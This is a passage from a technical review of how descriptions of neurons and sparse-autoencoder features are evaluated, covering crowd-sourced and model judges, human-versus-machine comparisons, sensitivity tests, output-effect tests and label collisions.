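With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.23$, three yes votes give a 66% probability that the concept is present, and two give only 15%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. Using these probabilities instead cuts the number of ratings by a further factor of about three. In the final study, each description needed 180 images and three raters, and cost $2.16.

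SigLIP can also supply $\beta$ separately for each image. If it gives the concept a 50% probability, two yes votes out of three produce a final probability of 77% instead of 15%. This makes the estimates more accurate, but they then depend partly on SigLIP's output.

### MAIA against simpler methods

The researchers used this procedure to compare five automated methods on 100 neurons in each of two image networks, at a total cost of $2,160. They did not include human-written descriptions. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) use language models to write free-form descriptions. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT pick a label from a list, which for INVERT was the dataset's own categories. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, but here it could use only one concept.

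| Method | ResNet-50, ratings only | ViT-B-16, ratings only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP's estimates | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in all four columns, and MAIA came last in three. The researchers think MAIA and DnD did badly because they focus on strong activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. MAIA sometimes returned only "Undetermined Selectivity". Linear Explanations is the only one of the five methods that fits its description to the whole range of activations.

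It also had an advantage similar to that of SASC and Transluce's explainer, because it learns its descriptions from SigLIP's labels. On ViT-B-16, it led CLIP-Dissect by 0.088 when the score included SigLIP's estimates, but by only 0.008 when the score used the workers' ratings alone, a difference well within what chance could produce.

MAIA did no better than much cheaper methods. This result is more secure than MAIA's exact rank, which is uncertain because most of these averages have standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, found the same two methods in the top two places but MAIA third.

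The 2024 human experts worked from MAIA's prompt and the same strong exemplars, so their descriptions may have been too specific in the same way.

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over complex ones. For example, one neuron in ViT-B-16 seems to activate only on Alpine ibex and other mountain goats. A worker who spends about a second on each image will recognise a goat, but may not know which goats are ibex. The resulting mistakes would lower the score for "Alpine ibex" much more than the score for "goat", even if "Alpine ibex" were exactly right.

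Raters can be more careful than the crowd workers were. On a test set of ten neurons, the workers' agreement had a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the study's authors reached 0.77 when they labelled images for the same neurons. A crowd might therefore have treated the SPAR researchers' qualified descriptions no better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Checking model judges against people

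Since people make so many mistakes, a model judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. With no human ratings, SigLIP had an error only about 15% higher than the crowd study's. It was about as accurate as 800 crowd ratings per description.

Other teams have checked language models in the same role. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes how mixture-of-experts models choose which few of their many sub-networks receive each token. Two people and a language model labelled the same examples without seeing one another's answers. The model agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference.

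How well a model judges also depends on the question. When Khan and colleagues compared their two model judges with human annotators, agreement (kappa) was 0.86 on whether an agent had worked out a circuit's program, 0.75 on the quality of its descriptions, and 0.48 on whether its planned experiments would test its hypothesis. Comparing a sentence with a known answer is evidently easier than judging a research plan, and people also agreed with each other less about the plans.

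A judge can be too capable to show whether an explanation helps people. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of why a language model answers yes or no, rather than descriptions of neurons. GPT-4 and ten people used the explanations to predict the model's answers to new questions. Overall, no type of explanation clearly helped GPT-4 or the people. On questions about hiring, however, some explanations helped people but not GPT-4, which did equally well without them.

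GPT-4 was also the better predictor on almost every task. However, a judge that predicts well without an explanation can't measure how much the explanation would help someone who needs it.

### How 97.3% agreement can mean a correlation of 0.74

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training better SAEs, reports the most puzzling figures. It used GPT-5-mini as the judge for detection and checked it against three annotators on 30 features. The annotators' yes-or-no predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time on average. But the correlation between their feature scores and the model's was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

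Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The match rate counts individual predictions, many of which are easy. In the paper's printed example, the description is about round shapes, and nine of the 15 test texts contain no word for a round shape. The correlation depends on whether the person and the model rank the features alike, and a few mismatches can change the ranking if the features all have similar scores.

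Each annotator made 450 predictions, 15 per feature, so a mismatch of 2.7% is about 12 predictions, or 0.4 per feature. When a person and the model disagree about a text, exactly one of them is right. Each disagreement therefore shifts one score relative to the other by 1/15, or 0.067. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and $d$ is the difference between the person's score and the model's, the correlation is

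$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the disagreements are spread randomly across features and favour each side equally often, $\text{Var}(d)$ is about $0.4 \times (1/15)^2 \approx 0.0018$. The correlation would then be 0.96 with $\sigma = 0.15$ and 0.75 with $\sigma = 0.06$. The second value is almost exactly what Jin and colleagues found.

A spread that small is plausible. The average scores for the five kinds of SAE in the paper lie between 0.88 and 0.92, so most features must score near the top of the scale. Even GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had correlations of only 0.81 to 0.94 when they scored the same features. GPT-5-mini is a reasonable judge of averages over many features because its match rate is high, but its low correlation makes it a poor guide to which of two good features has the better description.

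The annotators made predictions from descriptions they had written themselves, while GPT-5-mini used descriptions written by a model, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini can use a description that a person wrote. In effect, this was another comparison between people and machines, and the result was close to a tie. Whenever the two sides' answers differed, one was right and the other was wrong, so their average accuracy can't have differed by more than 2.7 percentage points.

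### When the same people describe and predict

In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, it is also hard to separate the writer from the judge. Participants saw five bird photographs that strongly activated a feature, each divided into a grid of 16 patches marked as low, medium or high activation. They described what the feature responded to, then predicted the marks for ten new photographs. Gemma did the same from written captions of the patches, with activations on a scale from 0 to 10.

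The researchers removed five of the 21 participants because their descriptions were missing or very vague, leaving 16. This should have raised the human average, but Gemma still scored higher on both features. It scored 0.66 on the branches feature, compared with a human average of 0.51, and 0.88 on the water feature, compared with 0.63.

Gemma's win is weak evidence that it wrote better descriptions, because most participants also identified branches and water. They had trouble with the predictions. Each person marked 320 patches, and the survey took 25 minutes on average. Some probably lost patience, and it isn't clear from the description "water" whether a patch with a little water in one corner should count as low or medium. If Gemma had made predictions from the participants' descriptions, and the participants from Gemma's, the survey could have shown who wrote better ones.

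The researchers also take the survey as evidence that their automated score agrees with human judgement. Across 14 photographs, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' average scores at 0.62. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the real agreement could be anything from slight to strong. The photographs come from only two features, both easy to name.

### When a model can replace a human judge

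All of these checks measure whether a model and a person give similar answers. A fair comparison of human and machine writers also requires the judge to treat both kinds of writing alike, which high agreement doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model took 0.05 off the score of every human-written description because the phrasing was unfamiliar. Its correlation with human judges within each group would not change, but the deduction would account for most of Transluce's lead of 0.06.

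A model judge is therefore good enough to compare two automated methods over many neurons or to check descriptions against a known answer, but not to decide whether people or machines write better descriptions when their scores differ by only a few hundredths. A large gap is more reliable, unless the people wrote conditions that the model can't apply, as seems to have happened with the SPAR researchers' description of "so far". None of the agreement studies tested descriptions like that.

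The comparisons still lack a check in which careful human raters and a model judge the same human-written and machine-written descriptions. The experts and MAIA each described the same 75 neurons in 2024. At $2.16 per description, crowd workers could judge all 150 descriptions over the full range of activations for about $324.

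## Tests of whether a good description amounts to understanding

Even a perfectly fair comparison of human and machine descriptions would show only which ones better predict a neuron's activations. Someone who understands a neuron should also know how changing its activation would change the network's output, and how the rest of the network uses it. Researchers have tested some of these abilities separately, and descriptions that do well on the easiest test often do badly on the harder ones.

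### Four things a description might let a reader do

GPT-4 described one GPT-2 XL neuron as responding to "days of the week". Such a description could help a reader in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| What the reader can do | For the "days of the week" neuron | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the strongest activating inputs | pick sentences about Wednesday out of random text | compare the description with the top exemplars |
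| Predict activation across the whole range | know which mentions of a day leave the neuron inactive, and what else activates it | try new texts that fit or nearly fit, and include weak activations |
| Predict what changing the neuron does to the output | name the words that become likelier when its activation rises | change the activation and read the output |
| Say how the network computes and uses it | name the parts that feed the neuron and the parts that depend on it | interfere with the connections between them |

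*FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating feature descriptions, covers the first three. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes FADE's four metrics. Clarity is a variant of generation scoring that uses random text for comparison. Responsiveness and purity compare the feature's activations on real texts with a model's ratings of how well those texts match the description. Faithfulness measures whether text generated while steering the feature matches the description. The FADE researchers found that methods relying on a single metric, such as simulation, often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions.

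None of the four metrics tests how the network computes a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats an explanation of that computation as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Recognising the strongest exemplars

Agreement with the strongest exemplars is weak evidence because, as Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out, it measures only recall.

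Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who compared trained language models with models that have random weights. In several settings, the automated scores for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were about the same. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still turns each word into its own list of numbers, so a feature can presumably respond to one particular word, which a writer can then name. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

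### GPT-4's most confident descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues re-tested the best of OpenAI's descriptions. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and drew 300 of these neurons at random.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. If the description was accurate, the neuron would activate on all of them. The team also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether it fitted the description.

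Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so the neurons stayed inactive on 36% of the inputs that fitted their descriptions, and half of the inputs that activated them did not fit. The descriptions did contain real information, since they predicted nothing when paired with random neurons. But among these 300 neurons, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

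The test counted any activation above zero, although GPT-4 had seen only strong activations. This cut-off was not the main problem, because learning the best cut-off for each neuron raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.56 to 0.60.

The "days of the week" neuron also activated on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it stayed inactive on days that did not follow "on". GPT-4 had noticed the subject of the exemplars but missed their grammatical context. Another neuron, described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", activated about equally on major changes. The team inspected 100 descriptions with errors of this type and found at least six for which the neuron activated on the opposite of what the description named.

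These descriptions could still get high simulation scores because, as with the "don't stop" neuron, the test texts rarely exposed false positives. Only five texts per neuron were random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the description is "2000 and 2001". If a share $p$ of all texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one text in a thousand, it is about 0.5%.

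Nobody gave the contractors' descriptions the same test, so it is unknown whether people would have made fewer of these mistakes.

### Features that stay inactive on matching text

A prediction can be wrong for reasons other than a poor description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, by Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu, uses a test that doesn't involve descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini received 15 excerpts that activated a feature and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

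The researchers sampled 10,000 of the about one million features in an SAE built for Gemma 2 2B and kept the 2,061 that were common enough and reliably activated on short excerpts. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth.

These shares, 6% and 2%, hardly justify the researchers' statement that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity". The true share could be higher, though, because the researchers excluded rare features and any that need a long context.

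The new texts that failed to activate a feature might simply have been poor imitations of its real exemplars, so people compared 62 of them with the exemplars without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the exemplars, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature. They would evidently have expected the feature to activate on most of the failed texts. A person writing a description from the same exemplars would probably have wrongly covered those texts too.

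One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on text about algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra. Larger dictionaries have more of these specialised features, and average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million.

Descriptions can add errors of their own. When the researchers included automated descriptions in GPT-4.1-mini's prompt, the new texts it wrote were less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting examples, the researchers attributed the drop to descriptions that were too general.

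### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to unrelated things, a one-sentence description must leave some out or become vague. *NeuronScope* describes a system that splits its first, broad description of a neuron into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and revises one description per group. The system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

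Revising the explanations raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, compared with the same system without revision. In one Llama layer, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. In each of up to five rounds, the system wrote eight candidates and kept the highest-scoring one, so some of the gain probably comes from having more attempts. The evaluation did not test the neurons' effects on the output.

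In one worked example, the system produced six final descriptions of neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, but these may not reflect six distinct meanings. One is about the "#" that starts a comment in Python code, and another is about the first character of a comment line, which is often the same thing. A third mentions empty double curly brackets, which are almost certainly the marks that the researchers put around active tokens. The same marks had misled one of Transluce's drafts. The final descriptions omit an early suggestion that the neuron responds to words such as "Calculate". Using a score to revise the descriptions made them more specific but did not remove the mistake about the brackets.

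### Predicting what a neuron does to the output

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons affected the output in the way their descriptions suggested. In their example, the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should lead to "2024". A researcher runs this prompt but gives certain neurons the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to "2001".

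In the experiments, GPT-2 XL performed tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. The team tested groups of neurons with similar descriptions, such as numbers, verbs or locations. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to the concept, then changed the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where the descriptions helped somewhat.

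When the team instead picked neurons in the same layers that activated on the relevant words in the test prompts, the effect was far larger. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, but the result shows that the layers contained important neurons that the descriptions had failed to identify. The team concluded that using the descriptions to choose which weights to edit would work about as well as choosing at random.

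Changing a single neuron did not change the model's answer in any of the tasks. A description claiming that one neuron controlled the answer would therefore have failed this test, no matter who wrote it or how accurate it was otherwise.

Newer work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has the same gap between finding features and using them. Researchers usually find features by observing which ones are active when a behaviour occurs, then use them by changing their activations. But as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains, a feature that is more strongly associated with a behaviour does not necessarily have a larger effect on it.

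### Describing outputs instead of inputs

The obvious remedy is to describe what a feature does to the output, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried in two ways. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's own direction, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. TokenChange raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the resulting list of tokens into a description.

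In the main example, the exemplars were about competition in business and finance, while the output tokens were about war. Neither description is sufficient alone, because the feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

The researchers tested descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers raised the activation of the described feature and of two random features while the model continued openings such as "I think". A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. A random guess would be right 33% of the time. The table gives pass rates for SAE features in two of the models.

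| Evidence behind the description | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 small, input test | GPT-2 small, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating exemplars | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| VocabProj tokens | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| TokenChange tokens | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| All three together | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |

Exemplars were clearly better for describing inputs. The researchers report that the two new methods were better for describing outputs. They often were in the main results, but the difference nearly disappears for the features in this table. Combining all the evidence helped more reliably, though about half of the combined descriptions still failed a three-way choice about what the feature does.

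The study also tested Transluce's descriptions of Llama neurons, which came from the pipeline that had outscored a human expert. They passed the input test 90% of the time, more often than any other method's descriptions, but did worse than the new methods' descriptions on the output test. This is unsurprising, because Transluce had selected them for how well they predicted activations.

Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features for accuracy about inputs and about outputs. They preferred the exemplar-based descriptions for inputs, the VocabProj ones for outputs, and the combined ones for both. The VocabProj descriptions did slightly worse on outputs than the automated test had suggested. The researchers think this may be because people struggle to notice subtle changes spread over many texts. The students judged only machine-written descriptions, so the study doesn't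 show whether people would write better ones.

The researchers also compared exemplar-based and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the exemplar-based one, and for 13% the two had no clear relation.

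### Linking the two ends of a feature

Later systems keep the two kinds of description separate. *ADAG* (2026), for example, uses one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it contributes to. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent called DAFI, which describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then writes a "functional interpretation" that connects the two.

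DAFI tests its own descriptions and revises them for up to ten rounds. On 250 Gemma features, the share of descriptions that met all its criteria rose from 8% to 80%. Much of this increase is expected, because the agent revised its descriptions against the same criteria.

The more interesting result concerns the 215 features for which DAFI had good descriptions of both ends.

| Relation between input and output | Share | Example |
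|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | tourism → "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" → British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

For most of these features, a reader who knew only what activated them would have had an incomplete or wrong idea of what they promote. The exact shares are less certain, because two researchers who independently sorted 40 features into the three categories agreed on only 70% of them. The boundary between "same" and "related" is also subjective, since limestone is a building material in much the same way that Malibu is a tourist destination.

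The functional interpretations need more caution than the descriptions of what activates a feature or what it promotes. One interpretation is that currency cues evoke related countries, because the feature activates on currency terms and promotes words such as "Somalia" and "Mexican". A judge model rated whether this connection was coherent and fitted the evidence. The two researchers' ratings agreed well with the judge's, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78. But people and models can both rate a connection as plausible even if the network doesn't make it.

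### Changing an answer without finding the mechanism

Successful steering can also give the wrong idea of how a network works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which is easier to follow in a simplified version with two numbers.

Suppose the first number is 2 when a text is about cats and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the network uses it. The second number is 0 on every ordinary text, but the output would change if it were anything else. A researcher studies the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two. On a text about cats the state is $(2, 0)$, so the amount of $v$ in it is $\sqrt{2}$. Copying that amount into a text with the state $(0, 0)$ gives

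$$(0, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. In normal operation, the second number never changes, so the direction doesn't carry information about cats to the output. It appears to because it tracks cats and changing it alters the answer.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because disabling a part that the network uses may change nothing if there is a backup, as in Llama's arithmetic circuit.

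Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want more support for a claim about mechanism than a targeted change with the predicted effect. They also want researchers to change the input's meaning in a controlled way, rule out damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and test whether another pathway could explain the result. By that standard, the effects that the SPAR researchers added to their descriptions after steering were hypotheses about the network, even if the detection score penalised them unfairly. Apart from the circuit studies, none of the comparisons between people and machines examined how a network computes or uses the thing described.

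### One label for 101 features

Human-written labels also fall short as explanations, because many features share the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, May 2026) re-analysed 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled for an earlier project on circuits. The experts had used only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82% of all the features shared a label with at least one other.

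(The counts are consistent with one another, with one exception. McCann gives 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, which makes 747, and the single duplicate entry mentioned doesn't explain the difference. The missing 25 or so would hardly affect the result.)

If a label $a$ covers $n_a$ of $N$ features, the uncertainty that remains after reading a label is, on average,

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

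These labels leave 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature is being described, as much as in a choice among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" may be true of all 101 features it covers, but a reader can't use it to distinguish them. A detection test would not reveal this problem, because it checks each feature separately against its own label. McCann proposes testing whether a description can be used to separate texts that activate a feature from texts that activate a similar one instead. If both features respond to plural nouns in general, "plural nouns" would score about 50%, no better than guessing.

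The figure of 101 somewhat overstates the practical difficulty, because the features are spread over 18 sites in two models (a site is one component of one layer), and a reader normally knows which site a feature comes from. Each site still has five or six of these features on average. Other common labels include "promotes plural verbs" and "singular subjects", so the project evidently focused on grammatical number, which would naturally produce many similar features. Some repetition may also be real, if a model represents the same thing in several layers.

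The experts often knew more than they put in the label. In optional notes, they wrote that some of the "plural nouns" features activated in algebra or scientific contexts, and that others predicted "are" or "were". One note reads "not sure if spurious". The writer of a short label may therefore understand more than the label shows, although a high score can also make a writer seem to understand more than they do.

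McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but did not measure this. Counting identical labels would be a poor way to find out, because machine-written descriptions are often so long that two will rarely match word for word, even if they mean the same thing. This method also counts the experts' "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels. A comparison based on McCann's proposed test would be fairer to both human-written and machine-written labels.

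### What rough labels are good for

Many uses of descriptions don't require an account of the mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of how it works is wrong. Despite their results, Huang and colleagues thought GPT-4's descriptions could help researchers explore hypotheses.

Cost is a large part of the case for rough labels. By Gur-Arieh and colleagues' estimate, describing all the features in Gemma 2 2B's feed-forward layers with VocabProj takes about 140 times less computation than collecting exemplars, and TokenChange about 390 times less. These methods also work on "dead" features, which no text in the usual collection activates and which therefore have no exemplars for a person or a machine to read. The team used the tokens and descriptions to construct new inputs and activated 576 of 1,850 such features. (Most responded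 to a single token from the lists, so the lists deserve more of the credit than the descriptions.)

Descriptions can also help choose features for steering. Liu and colleagues had a model read DAFI's descriptions and scores and decide which of 500 features were worth using to steer towards a given concept. Averaged across the different numbers of features kept, steering scores were 23% higher than without any selection. An earlier method that relied on an output score alone did slightly worse than no selection.

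When researchers already know what they want to control, they may not need described features at all. In a test of steering Llama's output language, a direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same technique applied to SAE features. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Descriptions are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because a researcher can browse them or group them by subject. A few wrong labels won't change the subject of a large group, but it could change if all the labels are too broad in the same way.

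When researchers search for neurons by label, omissions are harder to catch than false claims. If a label wrongly suggests that a neuron is relevant, the researcher can check its activations and discard it. But a neuron won't appear in the results if its label leaves out what the researcher is looking for. For example, someone looking for neurons that respond to "Facebook" would not think to open one labelled "days of the week", even if it responded to both. Recording which neurons activate on text about Facebook would find it without any labels.
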